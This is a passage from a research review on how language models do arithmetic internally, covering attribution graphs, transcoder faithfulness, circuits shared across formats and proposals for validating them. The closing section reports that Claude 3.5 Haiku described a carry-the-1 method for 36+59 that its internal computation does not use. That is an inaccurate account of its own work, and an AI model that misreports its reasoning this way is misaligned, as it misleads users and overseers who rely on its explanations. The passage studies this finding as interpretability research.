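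A model that writes one digit at a time must choose between 4 and 5 before it writes anything else. It could still work out the whole answer internally, but training rewards it for each correct digit separately, which makes working column by column more natural. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models with single-digit tokens might give different results. But having single-digit tokens doesn't prove that a model carries. Gemma 2 9B has them, and the evidence that it carries is still only a guess about some neurons in the tens column.

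The length of the numbers also matters. A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to determine a two-digit sum, because it is easy to estimate the answer to within 5. For a ten-digit sum, an estimate that close would have to be accurate to better than one part in a billion, so a rough estimate and the last digit no longer determine the digits in between. Quirke's models add numbers of up to 15 digits, so they need some way to carry information between columns. The bag of heuristics was found with operands of at most 300, where a model can add without doing this.

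Training data has a less certain effect. Ordinary text contains few sums that test long carries. Quirke's and Satariyan's teams both added examples with many carries, which made carrying matter more in training. When Quirke and colleagues gave a one-layer model more of these examples, it learned faster, but its final loss was no lower. More data could not make up for the missing second layer. Pretrained models have many layers, so a lack of depth can't be what stops them from carrying.

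Satariyan and colleagues think their findings complement the bag-of-heuristics finding, because pretrained models were never trained on a format with a separate position for each carry. That may partly explain the heuristics, but their experiment compared two formats for multiplication in one small transformer. Llama 3 8B differs from that transformer in size, data, tokens and task, and it gets 97% of short sums right without spaces.

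## Is the same circuitry used when arithmetic is worded differently or buried in a longer problem?

Most of the experiments so far used bare sums such as "36+59=". In ordinary text, arithmetic appears in tables, code and stories, often without a plus sign. If a model used separate circuits for each of these, the graph of 36+59 would describe very little of how it does arithmetic.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "What is 36+59?" in a conversation and found the same kinds of operand, add, lookup-table and sum features as in the shorter prompt. One of those features also appeared in much less obvious contexts.

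### A 6 and a 9 in a list of references

The team looked through ordinary text for passages where the "_6 + _9" feature is active. In one, a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature is active just before the year, 1995. The citation contains no explicit addition problem, but the journal dates from 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995.

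The graph for this citation contains five features that the team recognised from plain sums. They combine with two groups of features about the journal's age, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for those founded in years ending in 0. The model seems to have a rough source of information and an exact one, as it does for 36+59.

The feature is also active in an astronomical table that lists when measurements started and ended. Earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one started at minute 6, so the model predicts that it ended at minute 45. In a table of monthly costs, the amount rises by about $9,000, from $26,880 to $35,820. The feature is presumably active there because the thousands digits follow from 26 + 9 = 35.

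To check that the "_6 + _9" feature affects the predicted year, the team first suppressed it in the citation example. This had only a weak direct effect on the year, but it disturbed the later sum features enough to change the prediction. When the team replaced the feature with the one for "_9 + _9", the prediction moved from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This result is more convincing than the suppression tests on 36+59, where the wrong answers were hard to explain. However, the test covers only one citation, and the team doesn't know how Haiku recognises that a volume number calls for addition.

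### When the sum is only one step

In those examples, the model has to write the sum next. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the sum is 9 but the answer is 27, which Haiku gets right.

In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 have two effects with opposite signs. By default, they push the model towards answering 9. When the context shows that a multiplication follows, they also activate later features that use the 9 as an intermediate step. Features that represent the type of expression help determine which effect is stronger.

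This would let a model use one addition table for many purposes. The lookup-table features supply 9 whether or not 9 is the final answer, and other features determine how the model uses it. But the evidence is a single graph, which Lindsey and colleagues call suggestive. One test would be to suppress the expression-type features and see whether Haiku answers 9.

### Symbols, words and code

Larger tests have to specify whether two tasks might depend on the same neurons, represent numbers in the same way, or use some part of the model for the same job. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. For instance, a model could calculate 52 with different neurons in two tasks and still produce the same vector for 52.

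In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied widely with the format. Of 2,520 multiplications with answers below 1,000, the smallest model solved 73% as code but 21% as symbols. The largest solved 97% as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems.

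For each format and operation, the researchers used patching to rank the MLP neurons at the last token by their effect on the answer, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done for symbols. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they considered layers from 16 onwards. The rankings for the three formats agreed most when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and less as they added more. So the formats share more of their most important neurons than of their less important ones.

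They then held all the other MLP neurons in those layers at their average values. For addition and subtraction, about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough for nearly full performance. Multiplication and division improved more slowly as the researchers added neurons. Removing only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so they don't show that the formats share those parts too.

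One experiment used problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. When one format was symbols and the other was code or words, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% when the successful run was a word problem, but the results for code were less consistent. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

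Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The activations were copied from neurons that help write the answer, in a run that had already found it, so they could have overridden the failed run's result even if that run had used a separate circuit. The experiment does show that later parts of the model respond to these neurons in the same way in both formats.

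The neurons' roles are a bit less stable. For each format, the researchers labelled every shared neuron with the rules of thumb it follows. On average, two formats' sets of labels overlapped by 0.75, where 1 means identical. But only 54% of the shared addition neurons had the same labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%. Some of these changes may be small, because the labels depend on a fixed threshold.

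### Adding the values of variables

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) uses a model small enough to analyze in detail to show how a shared circuit can fail because of the input it receives. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, to add modulo 59, with each operand either a number or one of 12 variables. For example, given c=1, b=17, a=42 and then b+19, the model should answer 36.

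The researchers left out about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1+3 was missing, c+3 with c=1 was too. They also never showed certain variables in certain positions in the sum. In testing, the trained model correctly answered 99.4% of problems with missing pairs and 99.6% of problems with variables in new positions.

To work out b+19, the model goes through these steps:

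1. In the first layer, the 17 attends to the "b" just before it and picks up a label for that variable. The "=" token attends to both operands and picks up the same label from the "b" in the sum.
2. In the second layer, "=" attends to the number whose label matches, which is 17, and to the 19.
3. The head adds f(17) + f(19) to the residual stream, where f stands for its value and output matrices, and the MLP turns this total into 36.

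If the prompt contains 17+19 instead, the "=" token attends to both numbers directly, and the MLP receives nearly the same vector. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the last step and fed it f(a) + f(b) for every pair of numbers, it got 99.94% of the sums right. Its neurons use the periodic waves found in earlier modular-addition networks.

Here the representation, the neurons and their causal role are all shared, but the model's design made that likely. Its only MLP comes after both attention layers, so there were few places where the addition could happen. A large language model has dozens of MLPs and could contain several separate adders.

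The model learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 training steps. Its accuracy on sums with variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when the "=" token began retrieving the assigned numbers. But until roughly step 15,000 it still failed when b was the second operand, an arrangement missing from its training data. The adder already worked, but attention did not bring it the right number. Naganna and colleagues infer the same kind of failure in Llama.

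### Arithmetic or just reading?

If sums in digits and sums in words share a circuit, it might just be general machinery for reading text. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested this in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* by comparing ten tasks in five models. They kept the top 2.5% of edges as the circuit for each task, then tried each circuit on every other task.

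The arithmetic prompts had three terms, such as 2 * 12 + 3, written in digits or in words. The table shows how well each circuit recovers the whole model's performance on the prompts written in digits, where 1 means full recovery.

| Task the circuit comes from | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
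| School word problems | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Spelling out an expression in words | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Naming the first operation to do | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Naming a category, such as flowers for roses | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

In Llama and Qwen, the circuits for arithmetic written in digits and in words are almost interchangeable, which agrees with Rai and colleagues' results for two-operand sums. The circuit depends more on the task than on the text. Calculating 2 * 12 + 3 and spelling it out involve the same expression, but the calculation circuit recovers only 0.46 of the spelling task in Llama and 0.40 in Qwen, while the spelling circuit recovers 0.98 in both.

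Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits. The circuit for sums in digits recovers almost nothing on the pronoun and category tasks. But Llama's category circuit recovers 0.34 on sums, more than half of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. The researchers suggest that a few important edges may support several tasks, and they warn that circuits that share few edges aren't necessarily independent. Gemma's circuits are more clearly separate.

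In Llama and Qwen, the word-problem circuit does as well on plain sums as the arithmetic circuit does. This suggests that models may reuse arithmetic inside longer problems, but the evidence is limited because Llama answered only 11% of the word problems correctly and Qwen 37%. The spelling circuit, which does no calculation, also scores 0.69 and 0.78 on the word problems. A high score on the word problems may therefore reflect copying or reading numbers more than adding them.

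Kisako and colleagues found that the circuit for finding the first operation in an expression and the circuit for parsing sentences each did poorly on the other's task. They had expected that parsing might link arithmetic and language, because seeing that 2 * 5 comes first in 6 + 2 * 5 is much like seeing which words in a sentence belong together. The first-operation circuit was also little or no better at sums than the language circuits were. They suggest that models may handle several terms at once, without first determining the order of operations as people do.

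### The same number from text and from a picture

An image changes the input more than number words do. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions with answers below 100, either as text or as a picture. The model can get 52 from 17+35 or 91−39 in either form, and it writes the answer one digit at a time.

For each of the four conditions, the researchers looked for a small set of directions that control the answer at the last token. They trained a matrix R whose 22 columns are directions in the 3,840-dimensional residual stream, so that the following swap changes the answer:

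h′ = h + R Rᵀ(h* − h)

Here h is the vector after layer 43 of 48 on one prompt, and h* is the vector from a prompt with a different answer. The swap replaces only the part of h along the 22 directions with the matching part of h*. This made the model write the other prompt's complete answer in 69 to 86% of cases.

Directions learned for addition had 77% as much effect on subtraction as directions learned for subtraction itself, and vice versa. Directions transferred between text and images, with the operation unchanged, had only 53% as much effect. When the researchers took the change between two numbers in one condition, rotated and rescaled it, and applied it in the other, they recovered 91% of the effect on expressions they hadn't used to fit the rotation. Numbers are therefore arranged in nearly the same pattern for text and images, but along different directions, and the distances are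 about 35% shorter for images. Yan found a similar relation between digit directions in Llama 3 8B.

In Gemma 4, the 11 most periodic of the 22 directions recovered 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern in Gemma 4 isn't mainly a set of circles.

In all four conditions the model is about to produce a digit, so the similarity might reflect only the next token. To check, Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions into nine that can directly change which digit the model writes and 13 that can't. After aligning two conditions, they could still use those 13 to pick the right one of 20 new values 75.5% of the time. With 13 random directions that also had no direct effect on the digits, they were right 38% of the time, so information about the number is spread widely through the stream.

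The hidden directions affect the next digit. The researchers combined the nine visible directions from a run with the answer 52 and the 13 hidden ones from a run with the answer 57. The model still began with 5, and in 69% of such cases it wrote the second number in full. With 52 and 67, which differ in both digits, the most common kind of result was 57, which has the tens digit of the first number and the units digit of the second. Gemma 4 has therefore already worked out the units digit when it writes the tens digit, and attention makes that information available at the next token, so the second pass doesn't have to calculate the digit from scratch.

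The researchers interpret the hidden directions as storing the complete number. The 75.5% result supports this, since knowing only the last digit would give the right value about half the time. But the swaps show only that the model uses the hidden directions for the units digit. Three-digit answers would be a better test of whether it also stores the other digits.

These directions seem to represent the number the model is about to write, however it got that number. When the team asked Gemma 4 to repeat 43, without calculating anything, the hidden directions showed much of the same arrangement. A shared representation at layer 43 is therefore weak evidence that text and images share the earlier steps of addition.

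A second model, Ministral 3 14B, gave similar but weaker results. Swapping its 32 directions changed the whole answer in only 30 to 40% of cases. Replacing the hidden part made the model choose the other number's second digit 39% of the time, up from 5%.

### Where the findings fit together

The text experiments suggest that models do much the same late calculation for different wordings, but different work beforehand. Naganna and colleagues point out that the subgraph Mamidanna and colleagues found, which moves operands to the last token in two layers, fails on word problems and code. In those formats, a model first has to find the operands and determine what to do with them. The small transformer's extra step for looking up b is a simple version of this.

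The findings on longer expressions are harder to reconcile. In Haiku, features for the type of expression help determine what happens to the result of 4 + 5. In Llama and Qwen, the circuit for naming the first operation contributes little to calculating the answer. Both the models and the tasks differ between these findings. A model could recognise the form (a + b) * c and answer correctly without using the circuit it needs to name the first operation.

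The neuron results are also in some tension with the direction results. A neuron writes along the same direction on every prompt, so copying activations between formats could work in Llama only if symbols, words and code use compatible directions. In Gemma 4, text and images use directions that are only partly compatible. Images may differ more from text than code does, or the two models may differ. Neither team ran the other's test, so either explanation is possible.

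Two operations can share directions without sharing the same neurons. In Gemma 4, directions learned for one operation had 77% of the usual effect on the other, while Nikankin and colleagues found that the important neurons for two operations overlapped only partly. These results come from different models and measure different things, but they are compatible because many neurons can write along the same direction. A model could therefore use partly different neurons to calculate 52 by addition and by subtraction, but represent the result in much the same way.

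## How far can such a graph be trusted?

The patching experiments on Llama and Gemma changed the models' own activations, but an attribution graph describes an imitation of a model. The graph can therefore be wrong about the original model even when the software has calculated every edge correctly.

### How good is the imitation?

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer research model has a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, which is roughly the share of the MLPs' output that its features fail to reproduce. Haiku's largest CLT has an error of 21.7%, even though it uses more active features per token (235, compared with 88 for the smaller model). Haiku's addition features have cleaner patterns than the smaller model's, but they come from a transcoder with almost twice the error.

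The 18-layer replacement model's top token matched the original model's 50% of the time. The test was demanding, because Ameisen's team kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Most short sums would probably have been too easy to include, so we can't tell from this figure how well the features alone would do on 36+59.

Error nodes in an attribution graph stand for the parts of the model's computation that the CLT fails to reproduce, and where they dominate, the graph can't show what led to the output. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for malware and gave it to Haiku. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace what had led Haiku to refuse. The best reason to expect fewer errors on a short sum is that it is much more like the text the CLT was trained on.

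A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better graph. In their joint review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues found that adding a plain linear connection to each per-layer transcoder in GPT-2 reduced the error but didn't improve the replacement score. Fine-tuning the transcoders together brought the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's but didn't raise the score either.

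Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether transcoders are better than the model's own neurons. Ameisen's team found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than a version of the model with every neuron below a threshold switched off. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) instead used a baseline that keeps a limited number of neurons and, in some variants, adds a small learned correction. Transcoders had a similar reconstruction error to the corrected variants, but they changed the model's final predictions substantially more than any neuron variant did.

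Newer transcoders have improved the scores a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that divides a fixed number of active features among the layers as needed. With 360 active features per token, it beat per-layer transcoders by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on the completeness score, averaged over 100 prompts.

### Do changes have the predicted effects?

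Reconstruction scores can't show whether the edges are right, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the edges separately. They removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much each later feature changed in the original model. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly. In a similar test on the final output, a feature's total influence predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edges or its activation did.

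A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify features that matter. But the calculation ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether a feature promotes or suppresses another. Interventions with frozen attention are also almost certain to confirm a feature's direct effects, so some of the agreement is to be expected.

A harder test is to make the same small change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compare the effects in later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37°) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Both measures got worse with every further layer.

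The effects in the local replacement model differed from those in the original model much more in size than in direction. The largest transcoders did worst, even though they have the lowest reconstruction error. Ameisen's team suspects that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream also increases the number the model divides it by, which limits the change. The local replacement model keeps that number fixed, so it doesn't limit the change in this way.

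These results fit the interventions on 36+59, where suppressing a feature usually weakened the right path but produced a wrong answer that nobody had predicted. The best defence of the graph is that the team made those interventions in Haiku itself. The separation between the last digit and the rough size therefore doesn't depend on the local replacement model being accurate many layers later, although the exact weights of long paths do.

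### Is the lookup table really a helix?

Researchers have found numbers arranged on a helix in GPT-J, and a feature in Haiku for a pair of numbers, one ending in 6 and the other in 9. According to Lindsey and colleagues, transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like the helix. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not to keep neighbouring numbers close together, so they can cut a continuous curve into many separate features.

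The two descriptions can still be of the same mechanism. Suppose a feature reads the position of each operand on the circle with period 10, and its input is

cos(36° × (a − 6)) + cos(36° × (b − 9))

This is 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. If either digit is different, it is at most 1.81. With a threshold of 1.9, the feature is active for exactly the pairs in the "_6 + _9" operand plot. A hundred such features would cover every pair of last digits. Each could write the point for the correct digit on the circle of answers, so the model would have both a lookup table and a circle.

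Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as showing high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. They point out that some have operand plots like those of GPT-J's neurons, which Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled as sums of waves with a threshold. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) distinguishes between a description that is more complicated than it needs to be and one that is false, which people often confuse. If many discrete features accurately approximate one continuous structure, the description is needlessly complicated but not false.

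The tables may be partly an artefact of the training penalty, which is close to a count of active features. A unit that follows a wave in a and b might be active on half of all sums, so a method based on waves needs many units at once. A table needs only one active entry for each sum. The penalty therefore favours the table even if the original model contains no unit for 6 and 9.

The people who build these tools share this concern. Some features in GPT-2's "greater than" graph are active only for years close to 1711, and the joint review attributes such narrow features to the way sparse transcoders are trained. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues call the lookup-table account of addition "accurate in some sense", but say it misses key structure and is highly inefficient. They think a transcoder would probably need an astronomical number of features to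 capture everything a model does.

The parallelogram argument doesn't settle the matter, because neurons that follow broad waves satisfy it just as well as a table of digit pairs.

Evidence from neurons supports only part of the graph. Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for sums with a particular last digit, without using a transcoder, so features like "sum = _5" have real counterparts in at least one model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are essentially individual neurons. The neuron studies described so far are little help with digit pairs, since Nikankin and colleagues had no category for them.

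The helix is also an imperfect standard for judging the tables. *Convergent Evolution* points out that earlier studies of periodic number representations documented the waves without testing whether they separate numbers by remainder. Haiku also has features for numbers that start with 95, and these features don't have a simple description in terms of waves.

Most likely, Haiku does handle the last digit separately, but the transcoder makes the work look more sharply divided into individual digit pairs than it is.

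### Mechanisms that the model doesn't have

A transcoder can also give the right output by a method that the original network doesn't use. Olah shows this with a network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. For each number x, the network adds the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).

A transcoder trained on random inputs found this solution. When the training data repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the transcoder learned a feature that activated on p and output p as the answer, even when p made up only 5% of the data. The features for the first three numbers shifted so that they stayed off for p.

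The answer is still right, since p is its own absolute value, and the penalty is lower because one feature is active instead of three. But the transcoder has memorised this case, while the original network processes p like any other input.

The two networks behave differently when the input changes slightly. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output of the original network changes. The memorised feature responds to the sum of the first three numbers, so it changes all three outputs. The two networks therefore have very different Jacobians (tables of how much each output responds to each input) on p.

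Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds this difference to the training loss:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Calculating it in full would take an enormous amount of computation, but comparing how the two networks respond to small random changes gives the same result on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, but the features for the first three numbers were still slightly wrong.

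Matching the transcoder's Jacobian to the model's may not work as well on a language model. A transcoder could improve the match artificially by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which change the Jacobian but add little to the training loss. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian includes small effects from those other things, which a good explanation should leave out. Olah presents this work as preliminary, comparable to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

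In arithmetic, the equivalent of p might be 2+2. People write it far more often than 36+59, so a transcoder could learn a separate feature for it even if the model adds 2 and 2 in the usual way. In a graph, the sum would then look like a memorised fact. This is less likely to have happened with the "_6 + _9" feature, because it is active on a hundred different sums, as well as in citations and tables.

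Olah also argues that a per-layer transcoder can't use a method too different from the model's, because it has to match the model after every layer. He compares this to sorting a list. Two programs can sort in different ways, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably using the same method.

### When several steps become one

This protection is weaker for a CLT, because a feature in the first layer can directly supply part of the tenth layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML paper, tests the consequences in a small model of Boolean logic whose mechanism is known. The CLTs could represent a multi-step circuit as a sum of single-step circuits that gave the same answers.

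A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reproduce a network's outputs while hiding one of its steps. For example, a network could compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) by computing the two XORs in its first layer and combining them in its second. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so only four of the 16 possible inputs make the whole expression true. A CLT can have one first-layer feature for each of these four that writes directly to the second layer's output. Every answer is then correct, but the second layer appears to do nothing.

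The usual sparsity penalty favors one feature that writes to several layers over a separate feature for each layer, because it uses the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors. Two vectors of length 1 have a joint length of about 1.41, so writing to a second layer raises a feature's penalty by at most 41%, while adding a second feature of the same strength doubles the total. Writing to nine layers at most triples the penalty with one feature, but multiplies it by nine with nine features.

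The four features in this example form a lookup table, since each responds to one combination of inputs. This is another reason to doubt the lookup tables in Haiku's graph. If Haiku adds in several small steps, a CLT could replace some of them with a table. The CLT hasn't replaced all of them, because the graph still has a chain from add features through lookup-table features to sum features. But the direct edge from "_6 + _9" to answers ending in 5 could be a shortcut that exists only in the CLT.

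The replacement score can't detect this problem and may even reward it, since shorter paths lose less to errors.

Comparing the two kinds of transcoder is more informative. The ICML paper reports preliminary evidence that, in real language models, the two sometimes imply very different mechanisms for the same behaviour. When they disagree, either could be wrong, since a per-layer transcoder can also show steps that the model doesn't perform. Ameisen and colleagues published both kinds of graph for one sum, 5+3 in the 18-layer model. The same pair of graphs for 36+59 would show whether the per-layer graph has steps that the CLT graph lacks.

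### Transforms instead of features

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues propose replacing each MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT). A transcoder feature always writes along the same direction. A transform reads the whole residual stream and changes it in a way that depends on what is there:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The first part, φ(eₜ · x − bₜ), determines whether transform t is active and how strongly. The matrices Uₜ and Vₜ determine what the transform does to the vector x. They are narrow, which keeps the number of parameters manageable.

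This could suit addition well, because rotating a point by a fixed angle is a linear transform. For 36+59, a transform that is active when the second operand ends in 9 could rotate the first operand's point by 324°. That would move the 6 from 216° to 180°, the position of 5. Ten transforms, one for each digit, could replace a table of 100 pairs. This is a hypothetical example of what a MOLT could learn, and an operand plot for each transform would show whether it does.

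In the middle layer of Haiku, even the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the MLP better for their sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also much closer to the original MLP's than the transcoders' were. The transcoders' Jacobians got worse with size, while the MOLTs' were more stable. This makes sense because a transcoder with 88 active features can respond to changes in at most 88 independent directions, whereas each transform in a MOLT can cover many.

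*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) describes a closely related design, the Mixture of Decoders. Its transforms share parameters, so they don't have to be narrow. The design also gives a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders.

Transforms are harder to interpret, because it is usually clear when one is active but not what it does. Some seem redundant, such as a "France" transform that connects a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The graphs are also more unwieldy, since each edge must be labeled with the transforms that carried it. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

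### Why did the model look there?

For some prompts, freezing the attention pattern leaves the whole explanation out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of the "B" in the prompt, but not how it chose B over the other options.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score between two positions is

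score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position that is looking, x_k is the stream at the position it looks at, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for errors and constants. Researchers can list the pairs that contributed most. For the question about the war, the important heads were drawn to features for "correct answer" on the text of option B.

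They also had to work out which attention heads carried each edge. Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with that distance. The team therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge passes through only one layer. However, this makes edges through MLPs nonlinear, so they may be accurate only for inputs very close to the prompt.

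In one example, Haiku was asked to answer yes or no to "18+5=23?" It answered yes, but answered no when 6 replaced the 5. Two sets of heads attend from the "23" to the second operand. "Concordance" heads attend more when the numbers fit together, and "discordance" heads attend more when they don't. On the "23", features for numbers separated by an interval of 5 raise the concordance heads' attention scores if the operand is 5 and lower them if it is 6. These features have the opposite effects on the discordance heads' scores.

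To check whether 18+5 is 23, Haiku seems to test whether 5 fits the gap between 18 and 23. The team found no clear evidence that it first works out 18+5 and then compares the result with 23. A graph of how a model calculates a sum may therefore not show how it checks one. The strongest tests of these heads used a similar question, about whether bananas are yellow. Changing the colour features that the heads read switched Haiku's answer from yes to no.

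The method explains individual attention scores, but how much a head attends to a position depends on that position's score relative to the others. A head may attend to one number because its score is high or because all the other scores are low, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for the second kind of effect by hand.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, makes similar graphs with complete replacement models, which use transcoders for the MLPs and another sparse network, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), for the attention layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can draw these graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Clicking an attention node shows which pairs of features determined where it attended. The published example is the Dallas prompt, but users can also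 enter a sum.

In an earlier and much more limited test of the idea, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced both the attention and the MLPs of a two-layer transformer and recovered a clear graph of how the model repeats a pattern from earlier in the text. The model was too weak to show much else. Replacing attention also adds a second imitation that can be inaccurate.

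Frozen attention is probably a smaller problem for bare sums than for multiple-choice questions. The heads that Mamidanna and colleagues found in Llama mostly attend to a particular operand, whatever its value, so the important differences between sums are in the information the heads move.

### Silent features and single prompts

A graph normally includes only active features, but a feature can matter because something has switched it off. In Haiku, for example, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examining the features active in either.

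The same approach would work for addition. If Haiku has a feature that keeps the answer in the eighties unless the last digits produce a carry, that feature won't appear in the graph of 36+59, but it could appear in the graph of 36+51, which makes 87. Running all 10,000 sums gives every possible comparison, as long as researchers look for features that turn off as well as those that turn on.

Running every sum also helps because each graph follows only one calculation. The map of addition features in the 18-layer model covers many sums at once, but the size of its virtual weights may be a poor guide to their importance. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, measured how individual virtual weights affect a trained transformer's loss. Helpful and harmful weights appeared at every size, so a list of the largest ones can miss important connections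 and include damaging ones.

The operand plots in the addition map partly protect readers against this. To get closer to a general algorithm, Lindsey and colleagues suggest automatically merging graphs from many prompts, or training a new kind of replacement model that preserves the relationships between inputs.

### How much depends on the researcher?

Researchers choose which features to show, which to group together and what to call them. Ameisen's team sometimes put features in groups they fit only loosely. One feature in the "Michael Jordan" group, for instance, is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. The team also says its labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

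A larger transcoder doesn't solve this. When the researchers looked for features that make Haiku say "during", the features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Researchers then have to group more features, which leaves more to their judgement.

A person who groups a graph's features by hand can make the model's method look neater than it is without noticing. If they expect one path for the last digit and another for the size of the answer, they can put an ambiguous feature in whichever group makes the diagram clearer. Automatic grouping removes some of this freedom, but someone still has to choose the number of groups or the information the program uses.

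Feature labels are easier to check for addition than for most topics. A feature labeled "_6 + _9" should activate on a specific 100 of the 10,000 sums, so anyone can count how many of those activate it and how many others do. Groups of features are harder to check, but two teams could group the same features independently and see whether their diagrams predict the same results when they change a group. If only one grouping predicts well, that is a reason to prefer it.

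### What would validate an arithmetic graph?

In a convincing test, researchers would predict the model's answers and fix the groups, labels, layers and strength of each change before seeing any results. They would then replace features with ones from another sum, at their normal strength, instead of flipping signs. If they replaced "_6 + _9" with "_6 + _8" in 36+59, the original model should answer 94. They could do this for several hundred random sums and report how often the model gave the exact number predicted. Baeumel and colleagues managed 51% with neurons in Llama 3 8B, which is a useful comparison. Random features with the same total activation would serve as a control.

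The error nodes need a separate test. Their values come from the prompt under study, so they may already contain part of the answer. Researchers could replace each value with its average over all 10,000 sums. If the features do the calculation, the graph should still give 95. Otherwise, some of the arithmetic is in the error nodes, which researchers can't interpret.

The same steps should also appear in a second CLT trained from a new random initialization, in per-layer transcoders and in a graph of neurons. At least some of the interventions should let attention change, since freezing it could hide a way for the model to compensate.

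Researchers could test whether a model adds by lookup table or by rotation by giving it a value between two digits. In a model known to represent last digits on a circle, they could set the first operand's last digit to the point halfway between 6 and 7, and the second's to 9. If the model adds by rotation, it should give 5 and 6 about equal probability, and those probabilities should change gradually as the researchers move the point. If the original model's output changes smoothly but the replacement model's jumps from one digit to the other, the abrupt steps in the table come from the transcoder.

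The graph should also predict mistakes. The 18-layer model gets about 140 of the 10,000 sums wrong. Researchers could use the graph's features to predict which sums the model gets wrong and what answers it gives. A transcoder could match the correct answers with any correct method of addition, but it is much less likely to reproduce the model's mistakes by accident.

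## Can the graph show whether a model's stated working is true?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59 in one word and got 95. When they asked how it got that, its explanation was that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. The graph for the answer 95 has the same paths for the last digit and the rough size as the graph of the bare sum. None of the features the team describes carries a 1 into the tens column.

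### Learning to explain and learning to add

The team thinks Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe the school method. It learned to add through a different process, in which training adjusted its weights until it produced the right answers. Neither process checks that the explanation matches the calculation.

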